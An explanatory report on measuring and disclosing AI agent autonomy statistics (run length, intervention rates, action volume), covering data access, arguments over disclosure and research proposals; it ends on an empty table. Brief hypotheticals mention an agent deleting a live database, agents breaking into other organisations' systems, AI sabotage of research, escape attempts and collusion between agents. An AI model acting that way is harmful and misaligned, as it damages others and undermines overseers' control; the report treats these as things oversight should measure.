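# Public Reporting of Statistics on Deployed AI Agents' Autonomy: Mandatory and Voluntary Approaches

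## What agent autonomy statistics are and who holds the data

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying a plane ticket, whereas a chatbot without tools can only reply in text. An agent can take many such actions in a row before anyone looks at the result. Its autonomy is how far it acts without human direction or approval in actual use.

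Agent autonomy statistics measure how independently AI agents act. The usual ones are run length (how long an agent works before it stops or a person steps in), intervention rate (how often people interrupt, correct or take over) and action volume (how many actions agents take in a given period). Each is an aggregate across many users or runs and doesn't describe any single one. The companies that build and run agents hold most of the underlying records. Whether they should report the figures to a regulator or to the public is an open policy question, and much of the answer depends on how the figures are counted and who can count them.

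### One coding task

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programming work. Anthropic's developer documentation describes how it handles the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It opens auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent writes a one-line summary and stops.

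The five actions in that sequence (a test run, two file reads, an edit and a second test run) are all tool calls. The model chooses each call, and the software around the model runs it and returns the result so that the model can choose the next one. This software is generally called a scaffold, though Anthropic prefers "harness".

Most real jobs are messier. For example, the agent might find that the tests and the code set different time limits for a login, and stop to ask the programmer which is right. A minute after answering, she notices it editing an unrelated file, so she presses Escape to cancel the tool call in progress and types a correction. The agent then finishes the job. A setting determines whether it also asks her permission for certain actions. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, in Manual mode the agent asks before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions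 to the computer), while in Auto mode a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking her.

### Run length, intervention rate and action volume

Studies of run length differ on when a run ends. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own usage records, times the agent from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a public collection of coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them, times a run from the user's prompt to the agent's response, and a question in the middle does not end it. The programmer's exchange about logins would therefore make her job two runs under Anthropic's definition but one under *SWE-chat*'s.

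Clock time also changes for reasons that have little to do with trust. Faster models and subagents working in parallel shorten it, while harder assignments lengthen it. A company could also truthfully publish very different run lengths depending on the percentile it chose. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the median stretch lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

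An intervention rate depends on what counts as an intervention. In the same sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it. The share rises to about 50% if corrections, rejections and failure reports typed after the agent has finished also count. Whether approvals count matters too. When Anthropic published its study in February 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action; recent versions start in Auto mode. If every approval counted as an intervention, the rate would probably fall sharply with that update, even if users watched their agents as closely as before.

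Action volume is a count of tool calls, in total or by type. The total alone is not very informative, because reading a file and transferring money each add one to it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, therefore sorts tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Even a count by type gives more weight to jobs with many small steps. An agent that edits the same file forty times counts forty times as much as one that sends a single email, regardless of which action matters more.

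### Why the unit of count matters

A session is one whole conversation between a user and an agent. Two sessions might together contain ten turns, 200 tool calls and one interruption by the user.

| Unit | Calculation | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1 / 10 | 10% |
| Session | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| Tool call | 1 / 200 | 0.5% |

All three rates are correct, and they differ by a factor of up to 100. The quantities are invented but plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt on average and sometimes over 100.

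The rates also respond differently to change. If the agent takes 400 tool calls for the same ten turns, the rate per tool call halves to 0.25% and the other two don't change. If instead the user interrupts in three turns of the same session, the rate per turn triples to 30% and the rate per tool call to 1.5%, but the rate per session stays at 50% because only one of the two sessions contains an interruption. The average number of interventions per session would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. It can exceed one, while the rate per session cannot, because that rate is a share of sessions.

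"Turn" has at least three meanings in current use, so naming the unit does not quite solve the problem. In Anthropic's research, where turns are tied to prompts, the short version of the auth.ts job, with no question and no interruption, is one turn. In the company's developer documentation, a turn is one pass through the agent's loop, so the same job has four turns, three with tool calls and a final one with only text. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses an earlier release of the SWE-chat data and counts "transcript turns", which include each tool call as a separate turn. It counts 2,692,480 turns in 5,851 sessions, or about 460 per session, while the later release has roughly 13 user prompts per session. The releases differ in other ways, but most of that gap has to come from the definition.

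Some researchers count by task instead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two measures: the total number of human interventions on tasks the agent completes successfully, and the proportion of tasks it completes with no more than a fixed number of interventions. The first measure excludes failed runs. The paper's reasoning is that a user would probably reject some of the agent's actions in those runs and abort. Excluding them is sensible when comparing agent designs in a laboratory, but a measure of oversight in actual use would then miss many of the cases where a person had most reason to step in.

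### What agents can do and what people let them do

Autonomy statistics measure what people allow agents to do, unlike benchmarks, which measure what agents can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It describes an agent with the same model and tools at five levels of autonomy, from one where the user is an operator who does the planning to one where the user is an observer. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action.

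The two kinds of number are easy to confuse, partly because both are often given in hours and minutes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has estimated that Claude Code can solve half of the coding tasks that take a person 12 hours. Baumann and colleagues cite this figure alongside their 55 minutes, but the 12 hours are human working time, used to measure how hard a task is, while the 55 minutes are how long the agent actually ran. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so the word "autonomy" doesn't reliably distinguish the two kinds either.

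### Who can see what

Several organisations can be involved in one agent's work. For example, a travel company might pay for access to a developer's model, build a booking agent on it, run the agent on rented cloud servers and send it to an airline's website. "Developer" covers both the company that trains a model and the company that builds an agent product; the table separates them because they see different things. The deployer is the organisation that operates the agent in its own work or offers it to users. In this example, the travel company both builds the agent product and deploys it.

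| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its model, including the tool calls | How a customer's requests fit together into one run; human checks afterwards |
| Product maker | Whole sessions, if the product sends usage data back | Work that users do outside the product |
| Deployer | Inputs and outputs of the agents it operates, and its own staff's review of them | Agents that staff run without telling it |
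| Cloud provider | How much computing power each customer uses | In many cases, whether agents are using it and for what |
| Website or service | The requests that reach it | The rest of the run; often, whether an agent sent the request |

Anthropic appears in two rows of this table, and its study shows that the data it can see differs between them. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because Claude Code is its own product. Other companies' software sends requests to Anthropic's models through an API, and Anthropic cannot reliably group those requests into sessions. It can therefore count tool calls on the API but cannot measure run length or a rate per session. It also cannot see whether people review the output after it leaves the API, so an agent that looks unsupervised in API data may have someone checking everything it produces.

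In principle, the deployer has the fullest view of what an agent does. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that a deployer has access to an agent's inputs and outputs because it runs the agent, while a tool provider knows only about the calls to its own service. But statistics about a past quarter require stored records, and a deployer may choose not to keep inputs out of respect for users' privacy. Some cloud providers also offered business customers terms under which they kept no logs of language model use, or in Google's case kept them for only 72 hours.

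Those records may be held by someone other than the agent's developer. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's own machine. It can also produce telemetry, usage data that a product records and sends automatically, which may go to a company other than Anthropic. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the analytics vendor Jellyfish Research, combines Claude Code telemetry with data from the code-hosting site GitHub. An employer may know less than Anthropic or Jellyfish about the agents its staff use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how to find agents that staff run on company computers without approval, by searching for configuration files that reveal an installed agent even when it is idle. The detector reads only files in the user's profile, so it misses tool connections that a programmer sets up inside a single project.

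Outsiders can get a partial view from the tools agents use. Stein catalogued 177,436 tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software, and used download counts to approximate usage. The counts cover only some of the tools, and a tool may be downloaded without any agent ever calling it. Internal deployment and the use of open-weight models are even harder to observe from outside. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own models inside the company, so one organisation may fill nearly every row of the table. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so the developer may receive no records.

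### Choices in any reporting scheme

Anyone who has the records and a definition still has to decide what kind of report to make. Every scheme involves four choices, which are more independent than they look.

Reporting may be voluntary or mandatory. A company that reports voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its study, chooses what to measure, how to define it and when to publish, and can stop at any time. Under a mandate, a legislature or regulator can decide these things for every company.

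A report may go to the public or only to an authority. Authorities do not necessarily publish the regulatory filings they receive, so a legal duty to report can leave the public no better informed. Voluntary disclosure can also be private, as when a company briefs a regulator in confidence.

Data on agents also varies in its level of detail. An activity log records individual agent inputs and actions, while aggregate statistics are totals computed from those logs. Chan and colleagues place a middle option between summary figures and fully identifiable records, which is to provide individual records without the users' identities. They treat the number of records as a separate matter, since a party might have access to all of them, to those that match an approved search, or to particular ones for which it gives a compelling reason. SWE-chat is near the detailed end of this range because it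 publishes whole transcripts, though its compilers first run software to strip out names, email addresses and passwords. As an example of a regulator collecting identifiable data, Chan and colleagues cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects personal information on traders above a certain size to add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

Finally, a report may be routine or may follow an incident. Suppose an agent deletes a company's live database during a job that takes 200 tool calls. Routine statistics would count the deletion as one of those 200 calls, and if nobody interrupted the agent, the run may look smooth. An incident report would describe that call, what led to it and what it damaged, and investigators would want the activity log to trace the cause. But incident reports don't include the total number of runs. Ten deleted databases in a year could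 come from a thousand agent runs or a billion, so a routine count of runs is needed to work out how often such deletions happen.

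## Arguments for and against public statistics on agent activity

### Harms that show only in aggregate

The first argument for reporting is that some harms cannot be seen in a single agent run. Chan and colleagues call an impact "diffuse" if it is hard to observe and appears mostly across many individual cases. In their example, a company tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the final decision and analyses how the new hires perform. If it is biased, the company may not notice for years.

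Suppose, for example, that the agent passes 30% of applicants from one group and 28% from an equally qualified second group. At a firm with 100 applicants from each group, chance alone typically moves the gap by about six percentage points, so the firm could not reliably detect a two-point gap. Across 100 such firms combined, chance moves the gap by only about 0.6 points, so the bias becomes fairly clear.

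But run lengths, intervention rates and action volumes don't show this gap. Finding it takes data on outcomes by group. Routine statistics could show, for example, that agents now make half of the screening decisions at large firms and that people rarely override them. A regulator would then know where to collect outcome data, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than detecting the harm.

The same analysis covers risks from agents that interact. Automated trading algorithms fell into a destabilising feedback loop in the 2010 "flash crash", and agents built on the same model could share a weakness. A regulator would want to know how much activity in a sector depends on one model, which would require several companies to report using the same definitions. That favours a mandate over voluntary publication. Aggregate statistics help least with malicious use, because an enforcement agency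 has to identify the particular user.

### What tests before release miss

Developers could reply that they already test their agents. Chan and colleagues answer that testing before release doesn't account for what users and deployers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning the model, connecting it to new tools or building a scaffold that makes it better at pursuing goals. Tests can also measure how often an agent makes a mistake that an attentive person would catch, but not how many customers are attentive.

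*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, makes a similar case for data on chatbot use. Risk depends on both the probability and the severity of a harm, and tests reveal little about probability in actual use. Google, for example, stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Without knowing how many people had been asking, outsiders cannot tell whether the block mainly prevented misinformation or mainly made it harder for people to inform themselves. Data can also show that a fear is overstated. Parents and teachers worried that ChatGPT would cause a surge in cheating, but according to Nicholas, initial research found that high school students cheated no more than before.

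### Dependence on what companies release

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, pointed out that governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads with traffic counts, but had no comparable measurements of AI. They predicted that without them, AI deployments would surprise policymakers, who would then write hurried and uninformed laws. They also expected companies to fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests. This last prediction looks partly right, since Anthropic and the vendor Jellyfish produced some of the main figures on agent autonomy, although academics and the UK AI Security Institute have produced others.

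The remedy in the 2021 paper would not have covered usage data, however, because a footnote limits governments to the information that a standard customer could get. That access was enough for the US standards agency NIST to evaluate more than a hundred facial recognition systems and find that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. But a government that buys an agent does not learn how other customers supervise theirs. Extending the argument to agent statistics would require companies to hand over data they hold privately.

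In 2023, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI Companies Must Publish Transparency Reports* that companies should publish how often their chatbots produced each type of harmful output, and that legislators should compel them if they refused. Nobody outside the companies knew how many people used chatbots to diagnose themselves, or how often those people got wrong answers. Researchers can at least partly see how harmful posts spread on social media because much of the content is public, but conversations with a chatbot are private.

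Labour economists have a similar problem. Employment surveys can show that firms are hiring fewer junior programmers, but not whether agents now do that work alone or under a senior programmer's supervision. Intervention rates by type of task would help distinguish these cases if companies defined them consistently.

None of this strictly requires publication. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) would give usage trends and statistics only to governments, because they regard information on deployment as commercially sensitive. Information on risks and incidents would also go to independent experts and other participating developers. The argument for publishing the statistics is that regulators may not be able to use what they receive. Kolt and colleagues call the necessary technical skill a "new 'muscle'" that governments will have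 to develop, and publication lets academics and journalists do some of the analysis in the meantime. Chan and colleagues, whose risk analysis supports much of the case, do not call for any of their measures to be adopted immediately and want the side effects studied further first.

### Breaches and other rare events

Routine statistics are most useful for tracking slow, widespread harms and among the least useful for revealing a break-in by a company's own agent. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent sessions in a quarter, many of them internal tests, and the agent gets into another organisation's computers in 20 of them. Those break-ins would make up 0.0002% of sessions and, like the deleted database in the earlier example, would go unnoticed in the routine figures.

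Sampling would probably miss the break-ins too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies can keep costs down by analysing a small sample of interactions. That works for a harm that occurs once in a hundred conversations, but in this example a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the 20 break-ins.

A company can report an incident only after learning of it. If a developer first hears of a breach from the victim six weeks later, a duty to report incidents produces no report during those six weeks. Monitoring agents while they run and reviewing their logs shorten the delay. A reporting rule could still help by requiring companies to state when the breach happened, when they discovered it and when they disclosed it. Companies could also publish how many sessions they reviewed alongside how many they flagged, since a low number of flagged sessions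 might mean either that the agents were safe or that few sessions were reviewed.

Breaches by agents are a strong argument for incident reporting but a weak one for publishing averages. A rule limited to products on sale would not cover internal tests, though Chan and colleagues count an agent as deployed even if only its developer uses it. A company may also know about a breach and not disclose it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of incidents, capabilities and hardware stockpiles, but its minimum list does not include usage statistics.

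### Whether anyone would read the figures

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is the broadest attack on disclosure laws. It finds several hundred statutes requiring disclosures in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeding. It then surveys the empirical research on whether such mandates work and concludes that they regularly fail. A mandate succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies supply it properly, and readers find, understand and use it.

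They later summarised the argument in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), using mortgages as an example. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a simpler loan form that did well in experiments. But at an actual closing, borrowers receive at least 50 forms, which can easily total more than a hundred pages. Improving one form does little when nobody has the authority to reduce the number of forms.

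This objection seriously undermines a plan to print intervention rates on a sign-up page. It applies much less to quarterly data for regulators and researchers, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider expressly limit their argument to standard information that a law requires one party to give another who faces a choice. On expert readers, they argue that reliable intermediaries can advise people without any mandate. That may be true for mortgages, whose terms an adviser can read, but an analyst of agent use lacks equivalent access. The records belong to the companies and their customers, and volunteers' transcripts cover only a self-selected part of that use.

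They also argue that disclosure can displace better regulation and that companies tend to prefer it to the alternatives. This argument still applies when the audience is different. Legislators who had just passed a reporting law might feel that they had dealt with agents, even if the reports showed a problem that only a safety rule could fix.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) are less pessimistic in *Full Disclosure*. They examined eighteen US and international policies and found that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. But they think disclosure can work if it is accurate, stays ahead of companies looking for loopholes and focuses on ordinary citizens' needs. Their Transparency Policy Project describes the mechanism as a cycle in which readers change their behaviour in response to new facts, and the disclosing companies then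 change theirs to stay competitive. This requires both groups to build the information into their everyday decisions.

Agent statistics currently fit this cycle badly because it isn't clear whether a high or low number is good. A car buyer knows that a higher safety rating is better, but an intervention rate of 2% could mean that an agent rarely errs or that its users have stopped checking, so a corporate customer cannot easily reward the better company. Publishing error rates from a reviewed sample alongside the intervention rate would remove some of the ambiguity. Company-wide totals would be even harder to interpret, because they would combine agents that fix code with agents that move money.

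Nicholas addresses a related criticism from scholars of transparency, who say that such schemes are often designed without a particular user in mind and leave oversight to watchdogs with few resources. He replies that usage data has an obvious purpose as evidence for policymaking, and that lawmakers and funders of AI research are active. This was a reasonable description of lawmakers and funders in 2024, but his argument makes the value of the data depend on their continued interest.

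Even disclosure that eventually succeeds can take a long time to work. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, Graham gives the example of US corporate financial reporting. The laws that began it in 1933 and 1934 did not standardise the reports or cover railroads and banks. Investors, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on the data, and successive crises led Congress to strengthen the rules. She expects AI transparency to need years or decades of similar work. Supporters can treat this as a reason to start early with imperfect definitions. But such slow progress makes it hard to rely on the figures for warnings about agents that change every few months.

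### Report cards for heart surgeons

Published statistics can change the behavior of those they measure, even if few people read them. The best evidence comes from coronary bypass surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for the operation in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their published scores by turning away patients who looked likely to die.

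Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They studied about 968,000 bypass patients, whom surgeons can often decline, and about 1.77 million patients admitted with a heart attack, whom hospitals generally cannot turn away. If report cards had no effect on patient selection, the two groups should have followed similar trends.

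Bypass patients were less ill before treatment, with hospital use in the preceding year falling by roughly 4% to 5% relative to other states, while heart attack patients did not become healthier. A heart attack patient's chance of getting a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the increase was entirely among healthier patients.

Sicker heart attack patients did worse. Readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points on a base of 5.5%. Deaths among these patients rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. One-year mortality among people who had the operation fell by about one point, so looking only at them, as earlier favourable studies had done, would have suggested that report cards were saving lives.

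The result depends on nothing else having changed the treatment of heart patients in those two states at the same time. The harm to sicker patients still appeared when Dranove and colleagues compared New York and Pennsylvania only with three neighbouring states, and when they allowed for an existing trend. They also found a benefit, since more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. They measured at most the first four years, so they could not rule out larger gains later as weak surgeons improved or left the field.

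Later evidence on whether readers use published statistics is discouraging. *Influence of Cardiac Surgeon Report Cards on Patient Referral* reports that in 2011, after 20 years of publication, nearly all of New York's cardiologists knew about the report cards, but they made little use of them when referring patients. Supporters of disclosure tend to count on this kind of reader, an expert who chooses on behalf of others.

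### Targets, costs and rivalry

An AI company has more control over which cases it counts than a surgeon does. It could lower its intervention rate without changing the agent by excluding short sessions, classifying difficult work as experimental, or making the stop button less prominent. Self-driving car companies in California have faced similar suspicions about their intervention counts. For medicine, Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, rather than only those selected for an operation. For agents, this would mean covering every session of a named product, including the ones that users abandoned. That would make the statistics harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't prevent a company from making the stop button less prominent.

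Targets can be useful. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rank AI systems on traits such as fairness so that companies would compete to improve. A public ranking of autonomy, however, would reward companies for loosening oversight if customers and investors saw long unsupervised runs as a sign of advanced technology. Governments might also treat the figures as a measure of national standing.

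Confidential reporting would avoid most of this pressure, but it would also prevent outside scrutiny. Publishing with a delay, or in broad ranges, is a possible compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a narrower worry, that usage data would help rivals build competing products, and reply that the market is so concentrated that more competition would benefit consumers. Their reply addresses the complaint that disclosure hurts incumbents, but not the concern that the race between AI companies is already too fast.

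Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies can limit the cost of reporting by automating much of the work and reusing the staff who already label outputs, though judging medical or legal answers would require experts. They do not estimate the total cost. Counting tool calls and interruptions should cost less than judging whether advice was harmful, since software can count them from existing logs. The burden would fall hardest on small deployers that keep few logs, but a size threshold could exempt them. Companies may also fear that the statistics will embarrass them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the purpose of reporting is to find out how well companies control harm.

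## What researchers propose that companies report

People who argue for or against reporting often don't specify which figures companies would report, but several groups of researchers have proposed lists. A useful test of any proposed figure is whether two analysts with the same activity logs would get the same number.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, comes close to passing this test with two formulas:

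$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

On the natural reading, *N* is the number of tasks, *h* is 1 if a person stepped in during a task and 0 otherwise, *H* is the number of interventions in the task and *T* is its number of steps. If an agent does three tasks of 10, 40 and 50 steps, with zero, three and one interventions, the intervention rate is 2/3, or 67%, and there are 4/100, or 0.04, interventions per step. Analysts would still have to agree on what a step is, but the numerator and denominator are clear, and the survey specifies that manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks all count as interventions. The main proposals for company reporting include neither figure, and most of what they include is less precise.

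### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues (2024) assess agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents more visible. Each measure could also supply data for a statistical survey, though the researchers were not designing one.

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's outputs, such as a header on a request to an airline's website. The airline could use it to count the bookings that agents make. Chan and colleagues suggest that summary statistics based on identifiers could show governments and the public how much agents operate in high-risk settings. These statistics would measure the volume of agents' actions, and would undercount it if some agents carried no label. Requests are also easier to count than agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who propose their own ID system, point out that agents can split into versions, copy themselves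 or merge, so there may be no clear answer to how many agents exist.

The least intrusive agent identifier reveals only that some agent was involved, which is enough for counting requests. The most intrusive is unique to one agent and links to a card that may name the user and the goals the user set. Hadfield and colleagues suggest a middle option, a pseudonymous number like a license plate that a third-party registry could trace to the person or company responsible.

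In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them. This doesn't require storage. A deployer could count blocked payments and discard the records, though the software would still have read everything the agent did. The count depends heavily on the rules. If a deployer starts flagging payments above $1,000 instead of $10,000, it will report more flags even if its agents behave as before. Discarding the records also prevents anyone from using them to answer new questions later.

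Activity logs solve that problem, which is also why they are the most intrusive of the three. They can include an agent's running time and the computing power it has used. If they also record the user's messages and approvals, an analyst can calculate intervention rates. Chan and colleagues note that a user might start a second agent with the first one's inputs and memory, so investigators may need to combine the two logs. An analyst would then have to decide whether to count one run or two. Chan and colleagues also warn that if agents take over enough of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person. They therefore propose matching the level of detail to the risk, from high-level summaries or samples to a full record.

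### Models at work inside AI companies

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made questionnaire. It has 15 example questions about models that developers use for "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. The questions also cover models sold to the public if the developer uses them for such tasks. Three of the questions ask for something like an autonomy statistic.

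One proposed question is whether runs "generally" go unsteered by humans for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A developer with 99 runs of 20 seconds and one of ten hours could truthfully answer "seconds", although the long run accounts for 95% of its agents' unsteered working time. Asking for the share of agent time spent in runs longer than an hour would reveal this. The proposed question also doesn't specify whether approving an action counts as steering.

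Another question is what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what methods. The pipeline is the code and data that produce the next model, so an error or sabotage in it could spread to that model. The question covers all changes, but elsewhere the paper refers to the proportion of *model-generated* changes that people review. The two proportions can be quite different. If agents write 800 of 1,000 changes, and experts review 200 of those and all 200 human-written changes, the review rate is 40% for all changes and 25% for the agents' changes. A company would also need to know what counts as one change and who counts as an expert.

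The third question is what share of a developer's *internal* inference (running trained models, as opposed to training them) goes to internally deployed models. This differs from the share of *all* inference that is internal, which would show how much computing power the developer keeps for itself rather than its customers. The paper's explanation contrasts internally deployed models with public ones, but by its own definition a model can be both.

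The developer may also choose between computing operations, GPU-hours and tokens (the chunks of text a model processes). If a large model handles one million tokens and a small one nine million, and each token takes ten times as much computation on the large model, the large model's share is 10% of tokens but 53% of operations. Finally, the figure is an average over the month before publication. Charnock and colleagues want a report after any significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever is sooner, so a quarterly report would leave out about two months of inference.

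Because companies may not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues prioritise four. Only the one about expert review requires a statistic. The others cover which behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, and what safety measures are in place. A company that answered only the priority questions would not report run length. They also considered asking how many internal deployments were active at once and how long each had been in place, but gave these questions lower priority.

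### Public summaries and confidential detail

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This works well for safeguards. A company can say publicly that it monitors its agents and explain confidentially how the monitor works, since those details might help someone evade it.

Removing sensitive details before publication works less well for statistics, because a single percentage has no details to remove. "Experts review 20% of pipeline changes" is about as high-level as a summary can be, yet a company might not want to publish it. Computing power raises the same problem. The paper suggests publishing normalised figures, but it also warns that news of a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research. A normalised figure would still reveal the shift. The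 paper also proposes giving trusted third parties information about how autonomous models are, but it is unclear whether run length in hours is a sensitive detail or a publishable summary.

Charnock and colleagues say that companies will decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer, so the rule is more of a suggestion. Since some laws already require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, this discretion mainly affects what the public learns. A firmer rule would specify who receives each figure, but they leave that to future work.

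### Measuring the automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the narrower subject of how much AI research is now automated and how this affects progress and oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who know the code well. It could also narrow the gap, for example by giving researchers more time for checking.

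Six of the metrics bear most directly on the oversight of agents at work. The ratings are the paper's own.

| Metric | What the company would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts by a test AI that the company's systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| High-stakes decisions | Staff survey on AI's role in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
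| Researcher time | Share of time spent on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review, and time until discovery | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
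| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The other eight are scores on research tasks, comparisons of human, AI and mixed teams, misalignment tests, gains in computing efficiency, staff views on productivity, researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power, and computing's share of research spending. Run length and intervention rate are not among the 14.

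The retrospectives come closest to measuring the oversight gap, but a low defect rate can result from poor checking. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pieces of AI-generated work are defective. A company that checks carefully finds 80 and reports 8%, while one that barely checks finds 20 and reports 2%. Reporting results by level of review, as the paper proposes, makes this easier to spot. Red-teaming avoids the problem because the testers know how many sabotage attempts they made, although it measures what the oversight system can catch in a test, not how agents behave in real work.

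Computing's share of research spending is the most clearly defined measure. It is the cost of computing for research and development divided by total research and development spending. Companies already have the data, but the share is hard to interpret because it can rise without any further automation. For example, a company that spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on everything else has a share of 60%. If computing prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share becomes 9/13, or 69%.

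Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, for four metrics: high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and computing's share of spending. Industry totals are less commercially sensitive, but a regulator that sees only totals can't tell which company has a problem. The list leaves out the retrospectives, which the paper recommends to companies for their own use and describes as taking the most effort of the oversight metrics it suggests they track.

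*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) calls for more detail on automation itself, preferably a rating from AL0 to AL5 of how autonomously agents carry out each type of research task. Anthropic has published the share at each level for its research as a whole, and according to the paper, California's Government Operations Agency recommended making similar reports mandatory. The paper argues that a breakdown by task would reveal closed loops that these totals can hide. Suppose research consists of ten equal tasks, and agents work alone on three: proposing experiments, coding them and analysing the results. The total is only 30%, but the agents can run a complete cycle of experiments on their own.

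In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) object that metrics like those of Chan, Padarath and colleagues have no threshold at which a company must act. They also argue that an intervention rate doesn't show that anyone understands the work. A researcher could send failing code back five times without reading it. They propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If those people can't explain a piece, its development would stop until they can.

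This is a good argument against relying on statistics to trigger a pause, but a weaker one against collecting them. Governments find unemployment figures useful even though no fixed level forces them to act. The audits would also cover only a sample of the work, so usage statistics could help auditors decide which work to examine.

### Statistics on customers' use

For products in public use, Nicholas proposes that companies publish summary statistics on high-risk domains such as health care, finance and education. Companies would answer questions from experts in each field, look for unexpected patterns in their own data, and publish their methods. He limits the proposal to consumer chatbots and notes that companies often won't know why someone asked a question. A person who asks about a disease might be ill, curious or testing the chatbot after reading about its mistakes. Companies would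 have less doubt about how agents are used, because a tool call that submits an insurance claim, for example, shows the agent's task. But Nicholas doesn't say whether companies should count conversations, users or something else, a choice that would matter even more for agents.

Hadfield and colleagues' "model deployment cards" are the broadest of the 2026 proposals. They come from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Companies might publish the cards every quarter and share some information only with auditors or regulators. The cards could cover customers' misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards, as well as internal figures such as tokens used by each model, task success rates, escape attempts by agents and how long models "can run autonomously".

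That last phrase could refer to performance in a test or to actual use. "Escape attempt" is just as unclear, since it might include a single request to a blocked website. Hadfield and colleagues say that developers already have most of the data. This is plausible for token counts but less so for collusion between agents, another suggested item, because a company has to detect collusion before it can count it.

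### The proposals compared

An asterisk marks a figure that none of these proposals defines precisely enough to compute, usually because it is unclear what to count or what to divide by.

| Proposal | Figure requested | Unit | Reporter | Recipient | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
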